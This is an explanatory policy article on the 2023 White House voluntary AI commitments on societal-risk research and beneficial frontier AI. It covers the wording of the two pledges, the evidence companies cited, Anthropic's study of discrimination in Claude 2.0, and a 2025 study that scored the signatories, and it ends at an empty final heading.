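# The White House AI pledges on societal-risk research and beneficial AI, 2023 to 2026

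## What the two pledges said in 2023

In the White House voluntary AI commitments, 16 companies made eight promises to US President Joe Biden's administration about developing artificial intelligence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments on July 21, 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on September 12, when the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple joined last, on July 26, 2024, when the White House announced its commitment in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

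The July text is a White House document of a few pages, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers, with outside help (red-teaming); to share information about risks with one another and with governments; to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; to reward outsiders who report flaws; to mark AI-generated audio and images; and to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do. They also promised to prioritize research on societal risks (pledge 7) and to develop and deploy frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, to help address society's greatest challenges (pledge 8).

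All eight commitments are voluntary. The companies accepted no deadline, no penalty and no duty to account for how they had kept the commitments. The reports under the sixth commitment describe new models, not compliance. On the day of signing, the Associated Press story *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) noted the lack of detail on who would hold the companies accountable.

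The companies "intend" to keep the commitments until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force. They gave no expiry date, and Morar and Trivedi (2023) warned in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* that such legislation might be a long time coming in the United States. Because the companies stated only an intention, it would be hard to call it a breach if one of them dropped its pledges before any regulation arrived.

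### Pledge 7: research on societal risks

In the title of pledge 7, companies promise to "prioritize research" on the societal risks of AI systems, meaning harm that AI does to groups or to society through ordinary use. The title gives harmful bias, discrimination and privacy as examples. The companies did not specify what this research would take priority over, and they gave no budget, staffing level or base year for measuring a change.

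The body of the pledge is about something broader. It opens with an acknowledgement: companies "recognize the importance" of keeping AI systems from propagating bias and discriminating. That sentence obliges nobody to do anything. The promise comes in the next one, where companies "commit generally" to five aims:

- empowering trust and safety teams, the staff who detect and act on abuse and harm involving a company's products;
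- advancing AI safety research;
- advancing privacy;
- protecting children;
- working to manage the risks of AI proactively, so that people can have its benefits.

Bias and discrimination, which come first in the title, are missing from this list. The only research it mentions is AI safety research, a phrase used rather differently under the red-teaming commitment, where the examples are interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and robustness against misuse. A study of whether a hiring tool ranks women lower than men is not obviously either. A company could therefore pursue all five aims in the body and do little of the research in the title. The word "generally" weakens the commitment further. Companies do not "commit generally" in any of the other seven commitments, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine put the word in quotation marks when it summarized the pledge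 in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*.

Other commitments contain firmer duties on bias. Companies must give "significant attention" to societal risks such as bias and discrimination when red-teaming, and their public reports must discuss a model's effects on fairness. Both duties apply when a company releases a new model, so outsiders know when to check and roughly what to look for, whereas the research that Pledge 7 adds isn't tied to a release.

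### Pledge 8: frontier AI for large problems

In the title of pledge 8, companies promise to "develop and deploy" frontier AI systems, but in the body they agree only to "support research and development" of such systems. The body omits deployment, and supporting development is a weaker commitment than doing it, since a grant to a university laboratory would seem to qualify. The systems need only be ones that "can help" with the challenges, so the pledge concerns what they are capable of, not whether they achieve results such as earlier cancer detection.

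The challenges named are climate change mitigation and adaptation, early cancer detection and prevention, and combating cyber threats, but the words "such as" leave the list open. In Northeastern University's *Leading Tech Companies Sign White House Pledge* (2023), the academic Beth Noveck regretted that the list did not include strengthening democracy or improving how people govern. A company could count such work toward the pledge, but the wording does not require it.

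A second sentence adds two duties that the title doesn't mention, and neither requires an AI system. Companies commit to supporting initiatives that educate and train students and workers to "prosper from the benefits of AI". They also commit to helping citizens understand the nature, capabilities, limits and effects of the technology.

Most summaries left both out. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the pledge ends with cyber threats. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from a privacy advocacy group, reduces the whole pledge to "greater deployment of advanced AI systems". According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden said at the ceremony that the companies had agreed to "invest in education and new jobs". That was stronger than the text, which doesn't promise jobs and refers to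 supporting initiatives, which need not mean investment. The duty to citizens got even less notice, but it did appear in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the announcement of an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded five days after the signing. The four companies copied the wording on public understanding and the three example challenges almost exactly into the Forum's objectives.

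### What the fact sheets added

Most of the public learned of the commitments from a White House fact sheet. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists it as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet goes beyond the agreed text of pledge 7. After the promise to prioritize research, the administration added that the track record of AI shows the "insidiousness and prevalence of these dangers", and that the companies "commit to rolling out AI that mitigates them".

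The text contains no such commitment. The nearest phrase, "working to proactively manage the risks of AI", describes an effort rather than a product that someone could test, such as AI that mitigates bias. The most demanding version of pledge 7 therefore appears only in the administration's description of it. For pledge 8, the fact sheet keeps "develop and deploy" from the title, replaces "frontier" with "advanced", and omits the duties to students, workers and citizens.

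In September, for the second group of companies, the White House changed "insidiousness and prevalence" to "potential magnitude and prevalence" without giving a reason. The new phrase fits its sentence badly, because a track record shows past harm, while "potential magnitude" refers to possible harm. The edit softened the description of the danger but kept the supposed duty to roll out AI that mitigates the dangers. Pledges 7 and 8 in the September text itself, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, match the July version word for word.

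### Which AI systems the pledges cover

Under the July scope clause, commitments that "mention particular models" apply only to generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", represented by GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The September clause instead sets the threshold at the most advanced model of the company making the commitment. This suited the new group, because a company whose models trailed GPT-4 could have kept releasing models that the July clause didn't cover, whereas the September clause would cover its next flagship.

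The clause limits the commitments on red-teaming, weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports, each of which refers to models or systems in scope. Pledge 7 has no such reference. It mentions "AI systems" but never a model, so on its wording it extends to any AI a company makes. Some early readers took the clause to limit all eight commitments. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they would not apply to systems no more capable than GPT-4, nor, it seemed, to narrow-purpose ones. Whether the clause limits Pledge 7 matters a great deal for bias research, since much of the known discrimination came from narrow tools. The July fact sheet gives the example of algorithms that value homes.

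The scope of Pledge 8 is less clear. It does not mention particular models either, but it is about "frontier AI systems", a term the document leaves undefined. The scope clause uses "frontier" to refer to the most powerful generative models on the market, and Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, understood the document as aimed at general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum's definition likewise requires that a model "can perform a wide variety of tasks". By that standard, AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is not frontier AI, even if it is useful to medicine.

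The examples in the pledge favor a looser reading that includes specialized models. In 2023, a hospital looking for early tumors or an agency planning for floods would have turned to a specialized model well before a chatbot, so excluding these models would leave the pledge with little to cover in two of its three named areas. The fact sheet's phrase "advanced AI systems" would include them. A company that cites a protein model as proof that it has kept pledge 8 is relying on the pledge's apparent purpose, since the title and the scope clause favor the strict reading.

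Under another qualification, which applies to the whole September text, different companies "have different responsibilities depending on their roles" in developing AI. A firm that mostly builds software on other firms' models could fairly argue that it has less to do under pledge 8 than OpenAI does.

### What would count as a breach

A company would clearly break pledge 7 if it closed its trust and safety team, stopped all work on bias and privacy, and took no steps to protect children. It is difficult to find milder conduct that clearly would. A company that halved the team could answer that the remaining staff had more authority than before, since "empowering" is about authority as much as numbers. Such cuts are plausible. Nonnecke (2023) wrote in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* that trust and safety staff had been "first on the chopping block" in the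 technology layoffs of the preceding months. Releasing a model that the company knew to discriminate would contradict the fact sheet, but it would not clearly break the pledge, because a company can prioritize research on discrimination and still sell a discriminatory product.

Pledge 8 is even harder to break. A general-purpose model can help an oncologist read papers or a security analyst read code, so a company that builds such models arguably supports the development of systems that "can help" just by doing its normal business. A company is more likely to fail on the two duties the summaries left out. It would be in breach if it backed no education or training at all, or made no effort to explain AI to the public, though a single grant and a page of plain-language explanation might be enough to comply.

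The pledges also do not call for additional action, meaning action a company would not have taken without them. Yakov Bart, another of the Northeastern academics, said the agreement appeared "to merely endorse the existing initiatives" of the companies. After the change of administration in 2025, FedScoop made much the same point about many of the focus areas.

Some of the other commitments were more specific. Under the commitment on outside reporting, companies must set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who disclose weaknesses, or include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs. Compliance can be judged by whether such a program exists. Under the watermark commitment, companies must develop a mechanism for marking audio and visual content, include an identifier of the service or model that made it, and offer a tool for checking whether an item came from their system. This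 duty covers only systems introduced after the watermark is ready, and the document sets no deadline for that, but an outsider can still ask to see the watermark. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later singled out pledge 7 as the clearest example of vague wording among the eight.

### The case for loose wording, and the objection

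Supporters in 2023 mostly defended the commitments as a beginning. The administration called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Paul Scharre of CNAS thought them a "valuable first step" that had to lead to regulation, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told Common Dreams that they were a "modest, but necessary, step". Another argument is that voluntary measures, as Wang and colleagues put it, let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. The same text also had to suit a cloud provider, a chatbot start-up and, by September, a maker of graphics chips.

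Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, added a constitutional argument. A court had struck down a Maryland law on disclosing political advertisements because it compelled speech, and US courts might do the same to a law that required AI companies to open their data and models to outsiders. A voluntary promise avoids this problem. But she said the companies had promised tools to give auditors and researchers access to data and models, and the text contains no such promise. The tools it mentions are for identifying AI-generated content. Her argument also supports making commitments voluntary but doesn't justify making them vague. The bug bounty commitment is as voluntary as pledge 7, and anyone can check whether a company has kept it.

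Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that the vagueness could reflect what the companies were willing to accept. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the process in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023), calling it a "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" and asking for a wider public one. Morar and Trivedi wanted target dates, interim reports and independent audits, and Fist wanted a way for companies to prove they had done enough, all of which could have gone into a voluntary text.

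A few lawyers thought the commitments had more force than they seemed to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a promise to the public. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, pointed to FTC cases against firms that had falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs. It conceded that words like "prioritizing" gave the companies "wiggle room", but argued that the agency goes by the overall impression on an ordinary consumer. However, its examples of promises the FTC could already enforce were safety testing and public reporting. To bring a case on pledge 7, the agency would have to show that a company had not prioritized societal-risk research, which would require the company's internal budgets and some idea of how much research is enough.

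The remaining defense of the pledges is that law would soon replace them. Ee and O'Brien were unsure in 2023 whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Without a law on the same issues, the expiry clause never takes effect, and the loose wording stands for as long as the companies choose to keep it.

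## What companies cited in the first year, to July 2024

The companies did not have to report on the pledges, so the evidence from the first year is what they published or told people who asked. For the July 2024 anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, and Inflection, whose co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had left for Microsoft that March, declined to comment. In *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), Heikkilä rated progress on each pledge and gave pledges 7 and 8 "Very good". Two outside researchers, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reviewed the replies for her.

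Some companies also published self-reports on how they had met the commitments. Google did so in fall 2023, Salesforce in September 2024 and Anthropic that November. In January 2025 several more sent statements to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, which published them (Brennan Center, 2025). The later documents extend past the first year but are useful because some companies listed their work by commitment.

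### What counted as research on societal risks

Little of what the companies cited under pledge 7 was research on bias, discrimination or privacy, the examples in the pledge's title. Anthropic came closest, telling Heikkilä that it employed a team to research societal risks and privacy. It had published a study of discrimination in December 2023. But it also cited work on deception, jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards), models tampering with their own code, and how well models persuade people.

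Google's evidence was mostly about other dangers. It cited tests for dangerous capabilities, a study of how people misuse generative AI, and money for the AI Safety Fund, which it set up with the other founders of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists. Together they started the fund with $10 million. The fund pays outside researchers to develop evaluations and red-teaming methods for frontier models, and by November 2024 it had paid a little over $3 million to twelve grantees, according to OpenAI's statement to the Brennan Center. In their statements to the center, both Google and OpenAI listed the fund under the red-teaming commitment, not under pledge 7. The item Google cited that came closest to addressing discrimination was an award for 70 professors whose research addresses the needs of historically marginalized groups.

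Amazon and OpenAI mainly cited product features. Amazon had built guardrails for Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, to detect false statements and apply privacy and safety protections. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to produce hateful or extremist content, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, to refuse many requests whose answers would rely on stereotypes. Such features may draw on research, but they fit the White House fact sheet's line about rolling out AI that mitigates these dangers better than they fit a promise to prioritize research. OpenAI's longer list for the Brennan Center adds child-safety measures, an updated privacy center and conference talks. The only bias study on that list, which tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently based on their names, dates from October 2024, after the first year had ended.

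Microsoft's two contributions are harder to classify. Heikkilä reported $20 million in computing credits for research on societal risks, through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government project to give academics access to computing power. But Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024) described the resource as also serving research on infrastructure, health care and education, in addition to safety and privacy. Microsoft also offered tools for studying fairness, but did not reserve any of the credits for such work.

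The article also reported that Microsoft had hired 24 research fellows on AI and society, but Microsoft's *Program details* states that the company was not hiring the fellows, who were outside scholars. Microsoft gave each scholar's institution a one-time gift of $45,000 in the United States and Canada or $15,000 elsewhere. Based on the countries listed in Microsoft's *AI & Society Fellows*, the gifts totaled at most about $930,000. Two fellows worked on measuring the harms of AI systems and five on regulation and responsible AI in practice. Others studied copyright, drug approval, neighborhood power grids and storytelling. None of the thirteen topics mentions bias, discrimination or privacy, though the work on measuring harms could well cover all three.

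Companies outside the anniversary review cited a similar mixture. Salesforce's *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024) cited a paper on trust and safety metrics for language models, an open-source safety library, and funding for user researchers to work on responsible AI. Palantir pointed the Brennan Center to its privacy and civil liberties engineers and its founding mission. Inflection, replying this time, described in general terms how its researchers reduce bias but named no study. It also quoted the fact sheet's stronger wording of pledge 7 as its commitment.

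### One study in full: discrimination in Claude 2.0

The Anthropic study is a clear example of the research named in the title of pledge 7. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) examined whether Claude 2.0, then a current Anthropic model, would decide differently about two people who differed only in age, race or gender.

The researchers first had a language model propose 96 kinds of decision that someone might hand to an AI system, such as approving a loan, granting parole or offering a job. For each, the model wrote a template with a short profile, blanks for the person's traits and a closing yes-or-no question. A "yes" had to be good for the person. The researchers discarded faulty templates and kept 70. Human raters gave a sample of the questions an average quality score of 4.76 out of 5. Filling the blanks with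 nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups produced 9,450 questions. In a second version, the profiles stated the person's age but implied race and gender through a name.

For each question, the researchers recorded the probability p that Claude would answer "yes" rather than "no" and converted it to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so a bias remains visible even where the model nearly always says yes. They then fitted the regression y = Xβ + Zu + ε, where y is the log odds, X holds the person's traits, Z holds the decision question and its interactions with those traits, and ε is the error. The coefficients β give the average effect of each trait across all questions, and u measures how far particular questions depart from that average.

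The baseline was a 60-year-old white man. A group's "discrimination score" is its log odds of a yes minus his, so zero means equal treatment. If he had a 50% chance of a yes, a group with a score of +1.0 would have a 73% chance.

Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and every non-white group over the white man, and disfavored people over 60. When names replaced explicit labels, the advantage was much smaller, and for Black candidates it was no longer statistically significant. Rewording the questions as bullet points, as an emotional appeal or with typos changed the size of the effects but not their direction. The researchers could not say what caused the pattern, but suggested that the people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the median American voter, or that the model may have overgeneralized from training meant to counter racism and sexism.

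They also tried to remove the bias by adding text to the prompt. Two additions worked particularly well, one telling the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics and the other telling it to decide as though those characteristics had been removed from the profile. With either addition, the average score fell to about 0.15, while the decisions kept a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones. The correlation matters because a model that gave everyone the same answer would also score zero but would be useless.

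The questions were invented paragraphs rather than real applications with résumés or medical records. The study did not test how a human official would use the model's advice, and it left out religion, income, health and combinations such as race with gender. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that a good score would not be enough to justify using a model for such high-risk decisions. The scores apply only to Claude 2.0, a 2023 model that is long obsolete, but the researchers released their questions, so anyone can put them to a newer model.

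The study is good evidence for pledge 7 because it concerns discrimination, it found a fault in the company's own product, and outsiders can repeat it. However, the remedy was text that customers could choose to add to a prompt, which falls somewhat short of rolling out a model without the fault.

### What the companies cited for pledge 8

Under pledge 8, Heikkilä listed scientific models, disaster maps, research partnerships and work by paying customers. The table shows whether each of the main examples began before the pledge, whether it used frontier AI, and whether it was a public benefit or a sale.

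| Example | Begun before July 2023? | Frontier AI? | Public benefit or sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind) | Released May 2024, as the successor to earlier AlphaFold models | No | Both |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | Yes, with a first paper in December 2022 | No | Public benefit |
| AlphaGeometry (Google DeepMind) | Probably, as it appeared in January 2024 | No | Basic research |
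| Wildfire and climate maps (Microsoft) | The Maui fires came in August 2023; unclear for the climate maps | Probably not | Public benefit |
| Los Alamos partnership (OpenAI) | No, announced July 2024 | Yes | Public research |
| Clean-energy hackathon (OpenAI) | No, held June 2024 | Yes | Public benefit |
| Pfizer's use of Claude (Anthropic) | Unclear | Yes | Sale |
| Gilead's use of generative AI (Amazon) | Unclear | Unclear | Sale |

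The most impressive systems are Google's. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures and interactions of proteins and other molecules. Scientists can use most of it for free through a web server, while Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, uses it to develop drugs commercially. GraphCast forecasts the weather up to ten days ahead, which helps people adapt to climate change. AlphaGeometry solves geometry problems at about the level of the best high-school competitors, but is only remotely related to any of society's great challenges.

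AlphaFold 3, GraphCast and AlphaGeometry are not general-purpose models. In its statement to the Brennan Center, Google claimed to have deployed new frontier systems with potential in health, science and the environment, but named none. It then introduced these three with the phrase "Beyond frontier models". The best first-year evidence for pledge 8 therefore doesn't count if the pledge is read strictly, as covering only frontier systems.

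Microsoft used AI and satellite images to make maps that helped the response to the Maui wildfires and located people whom climate change exposes to hunger, disease or forced migration. This work addresses a challenge named in the pledge, but it raises the same problem, because such images were usually analyzed with specialized models.

OpenAI's examples do involve frontier AI, but on a smaller scale. It supported the hackathon where about 100 engineers, designers and product leaders looked for ways to bring clean-energy projects online, providing credits for its models, giving technical advice and helping to judge the entries. It also agreed with Los Alamos National Laboratory to study how scientists can use AI safely in laboratory work, which is as much safety research as an attempt to solve a problem in biology.

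Pfizer, an Anthropic customer, used Claude to gather scientific literature and to propose and check targets for cancer drugs. Gilead, an Amazon customer, used Amazon's generative AI to judge whether clinical studies were feasible and to analyze data. Such sales are the companies' normal business, but they can still serve the purpose of the pledge, because a new cancer drug would help patients no matter who paid for the software. Anthropic (2024) listed Pfizer under public-benefit work and introduced it as one of its enterprise customers. The company linked that work to promises from the G7 countries and a summit in Seoul, not to the White House commitments.

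Some self-reports cited work even less closely related to the pledge. OpenAI listed case studies of its customers, including the job site Indeed and the drug company Moderna, under the duty to help citizens understand AI. Salesforce cited a plan to reduce AI's own environmental footprint rather than use AI against climate change, though it also supported nonprofits that were building climate tools. Inflection described how it would assess large projects for society before funding them, but named no project.

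### Why both pledges were rated "Very good"

Heikkilä gave pledge 7 the top rating but called it an easy commitment to meet, because the signatories included some of the largest and richest AI research laboratories in the world. She judged how much the companies had done without comparing it to a base year, so companies of that size, which publish a great deal, could earn a high mark even if they had changed nothing since signing. On pledge 8, she found some of the work on science and weather exciting and noted that no company had yet used AI to prevent cancer, though she thought that a very high bar.

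The ratings depended heavily on what the companies had told her. Nonnecke, who had supported the commitments in 2023, warned in the same article that the companies were in effect writing their own exam. The reviewers were more critical than the two ratings suggest. Hindi (2024) reported in *Hickok*, for the University of Michigan, that Hickok thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI. Around the same time, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described adherence to the commitments overall as patchy. Researchers who scored the companies against fixed criteria in 2025 gave lower marks on both pledges.

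Alongside her rating of pledge 7, Heikkilä noted critics' objection that safety research takes attention and money away from work on more immediate harms such as discrimination. The replies partly support this. Testing for dangerous capabilities had a dedicated fund of $10 million, while the clearest piece of research on discrimination was a single paper by nine people. These examples are evidence of the balance of work in 2024, but showing that one kind of research had displaced the other would require budgets or staff numbers from before and after, which the replies did not contain. The body of pledge 7 also explicitly includes AI safety research, so a company that favored it was following the text.

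### Whether the pledges changed anything

Bommasani raised a more basic doubt, telling Heikkilä that it was unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have taken the same steps anyway. The companies' own accounts support this doubt for much of the evidence they cited. For pledge 8, Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, written within months of the signing, lists projects the company had "been working on", including breast cancer detection, flood forecasting and protein structures, as well as AI principles dating from 2018. OpenAI's list for pledge 7 includes a grant program on democratic input into AI that it had announced in May 2023. Even the discrimination study, which Deep Ganguli co-wrote, based its prompts and remedies on an earlier study he had led.

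Microsoft is the best case on the other side, because it made separate written promises just before the signing. In a document dated July 19, 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised to explore joining a pilot of NAIRR and to increase its spending on academic access to AI models, including for researchers at minority-serving institutions. It kept both promises in recognizable form. The $20 million in credits came six months later. That fall the company invited minority-serving institutions to apply for $20,000 in credits and $50,000 in funding each, according to its slides (Microsoft, 2024). The fellows program was also new, and Llorens (2024) described it in *Research Forum Closing Remarks and Announcements* as Microsoft Research's "first-ever" of its kind.

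Even so, Microsoft's actions are only loosely connected to pledge 7. The access program for academics already existed when Microsoft promised to expand it, and the company was already in talks with the National Science Foundation about the pilot. It described a national research resource as one of its longstanding goals. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* lists support for the pilot among the company's "additional commitments", beyond those it shared with the other companies. The White House negotiations may well have prompted Microsoft to make these promises when it did. If so, the additional action came from specific promises the company wrote itself, none of which pledge 7 required.

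## How researchers scored the two pledges on evidence to the end of 2024

MIT Technology Review's anniversary assessment of July 2024 relied on what six companies chose to tell a journalist, and it rated progress on both pledges as "Very good". In 2025, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories against written criteria, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies averaged 55% on pledge 7 and 35% on pledge 8. Rishi Bommasani, one of the four researchers who produced these scores, had also been one of the two outside reviewers for the 2024 assessment.

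### How the study worked

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions each based on a phrase from the White House text. Four indicators cover pledge 7 and three cover pledge 8. A company earned a point when its own public documents showed it had done what the phrase describes. It earned nothing when the researchers found no such document or when the document had too little detail to answer the question. A company's score on a commitment is the share of available points it earned.

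The researchers collected blog posts, papers, policies and technical reports by hand. For every question, they also asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done "since the beginning of 2023", and read the pages it linked to. They ignored news reports, leaks and outside analyses. They considered this fairer because each company then controlled its own score through what it published.

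Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, supporting every score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which overstates it a little. About half of the final scores are a yes, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, and the scorers' agreement was roughly midway between that and full agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, and they made their criteria more precise as disagreements came up.

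Companies averaged 52% across all eight commitments, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. An abridged conference version by Wang and colleagues has slightly different totals. Pledge 7 had the third-highest average, and pledge 8 tied for fifth with red-teaming. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies whose main models produce no audio or images got those points automatically.

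### The seven indicators

The table summarizes the criteria and gives the number of companies that met each one. The last column counts only the six companies that replied to MIT Technology Review in 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Indicator | What a company had to show | All 16 | The six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge 7: empower trust and safety teams | An explicitly mentioned team with enough resources and authority to monitor and address risks such as bias and misinformation | 2 | 1 |
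| Pledge 7: advance AI safety research | Research, or research tools, for building safeguards and running safety evaluations | 12 | 6 |
| Pledge 7: advance privacy | Efforts to reduce privacy risks in what language models generate or in how the company stores user data | 10 | 5 |
| Pledge 7: protect children | Partnerships against child sexual abuse material, and services and tools that make such misuse of AI less likely; funding outside research is not enough | 11 | 6 |
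| Pledge 8: support research and development for society's greatest challenges | A contribution beyond funding, for public benefit rather than profit, to a fundamental and widely recognized problem | 9 | 4 |
| Pledge 8: support education and training | Long-term, non-profit-driven AI literacy programs, open to all students and workers | 8 | 5 |
| Pledge 8: help citizens understand AI | Sustained educational work covering the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI | 0 | 0 |

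For pledge 7, the companies earned 35 of 64 possible points, or 55%. Each could earn up to four, and only Google earned them all. Adobe, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned one each. For pledge 8, the companies earned 17 of 48 points, or 35%. No company earned all three points available to it, and Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI earned none. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, but Anthropic had signed on the first day and was among the highest scorers overall.

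The two averages differ almost entirely because of one indicator, the question on citizens' understanding, which every company failed. Without it, the average for pledge 8 would be 17 of 32, or 53%. The researchers gave the point only for a lasting program that covered all four subjects the pledge lists. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI got no point for it because the fund's description mentioned only AI's capabilities. Microsoft's video series with the comedian Trevor Noah didn't qualify because it was a one-time effort.

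Anthropic and Meta had each asked members of the public how AI should behave. The researchers gave no points for this either, reasoning that consulting people does not teach them about the technology. That distinction is fair, but the demand for full coverage is harder to defend because the pledge doesn't say that a single program must do everything. A more lenient scorer could have accepted a few plain-language web pages and passed nearly every company under the same pledge wording.

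### Where judgment came in

The researchers had to add their own conditions to make the pledges scorable. For pledge 8, they excluded funding alone, although the pledge's text seems to allow it, and work done for commercial gain, which the pledge doesn't mention. Both conditions are sensible if the aim is to separate public-spirited work from ordinary business, but the researchers did not apply them consistently.

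Amazon got no point for research and development because its drug and energy services were commercial. Palantir got the point for a partnership with Tree Energy Solutions, a green-energy company, to use Palantir's AI software in the energy transition. Palantir's business is selling software to organizations, so it is not obvious why this partnership was less commercial than Amazon's services.

OpenAI passed for working with Color Health, a health-care company, to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment. Anthropic failed. The researchers recorded "no relevant evidence" for it, although its self-report had presented Pfizer's use of Claude as public-benefit work. Pfizer was a paying customer, so a failing score follows from the criteria. But OpenAI's partner was also a company, and the researchers did not explain why that work counted as a public benefit.

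Scale AI's point is the most doubtful. It was awarded for a partnership on international security with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Security studies have little in common with the climate, cancer and cyber threats named in the pledge, though the pledge's list is open-ended. When scoring the commitment on information sharing, Wang and colleagues cited the same partnership as one of Scale AI's commercial deals and refused a point. Cohere got no point for Aya, its project to make AI work in many languages. The researchers called Aya "highly commendable" but thought it too unlike established problems such as cancer treatment. Someone who ranked access to technology across languages above military analysis would have reversed the two scores.

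The education scores contain a similar pair of cases. OpenAI passed for a free course, made with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, that teaches schoolteachers the basics of AI. Nvidia ran a certification program for university educators and failed because the program was not meant for workers or the broader public, but OpenAI's course was not meant for them either. A free introduction for schoolteachers does reach further than a technical certificate, but the criterion as written requires programs to be open to "all students and workers", which would exclude both.

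For pledge 7, the hardest calls concerned trust and safety teams. Google passed because its team carried out ethics reviews and impact assessments before products launched. Inflection passed because, in a 2023 policy, it had authorized its safety team to block malicious actors. That policy predates Mustafa Suleyman's departure from Inflection, and the researchers had no evidence about the team's later size. Microsoft had a responsible AI council, OpenAI had a safety and security committee, and Salesforce had funded user researchers to work on responsible AI. These earned no points because they weren't evidence of a trust and safety team with more power or resources. The score of 2 in 16 therefore mostly reflects which companies had publicly described such a team's authority, and is weak evidence of how strong the teams were at the other 14.

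### Evidence older than the pledges

Meta earned two of the three points for pledge 8, and both depend on pages from 2022, the year before it signed. One describes work with Carnegie Mellon University on using AI against climate change. The other describes a free course in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, which Meta developed with Georgia Tech. The researchers had told Perplexity to leave out anything from before 2023, so they may have found these pages by hand. Salesforce's point for protecting children depends on a 2019 announcement by Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse.

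Removing the three points would lower the averages only slightly, to 53% for pledge 7 and 31% for pledge 8, but Meta's score on pledge 8 would drop from 67% to zero. The projects may well have continued after 2023, which would be compatible with the pledge, but a page from 2022 can't show that they did or that companies took additional action. Even the intended starting point of January 2023 allowed credit for half a year of work done before the first signing.

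### No indicator for bias research

None of the four indicators for pledge 7 covers research on bias and discrimination. The researchers took the indicators from the five aims in the body of the pledge, which do not include this research. They could have drawn a fifth indicator on it from the pledge's title. They also gave no separate indicator to the promise to manage AI's risks proactively.

Because of this omission, Adobe's research on fairness earned no points. Its single point for pledge 7 was for protecting children. Anthropic earned the point for safety research with its work on supervising advanced models and understanding their inner workings, and its 2023 study of discrimination in Claude 2.0 did not affect its score. A company could score 100% on pledge 7 without doing any research on discrimination.

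The indicators for public reports and red-teaming do include bias, but they measure what a company checks and discloses about its own models, not whether it made research on bias a priority.

Privacy, the other subject in the title, does have an indicator, but a company could pass it without doing any research. OpenAI passed because it had a page explaining how it tries to keep personal information out of its training and its models' answers. Anthropic failed for lack of evidence, although it had told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that it employed a team to research societal risks and privacy. The researchers did not count statements to the press, so Anthropic would have needed to publish the evidence itself.

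### Silence as failure

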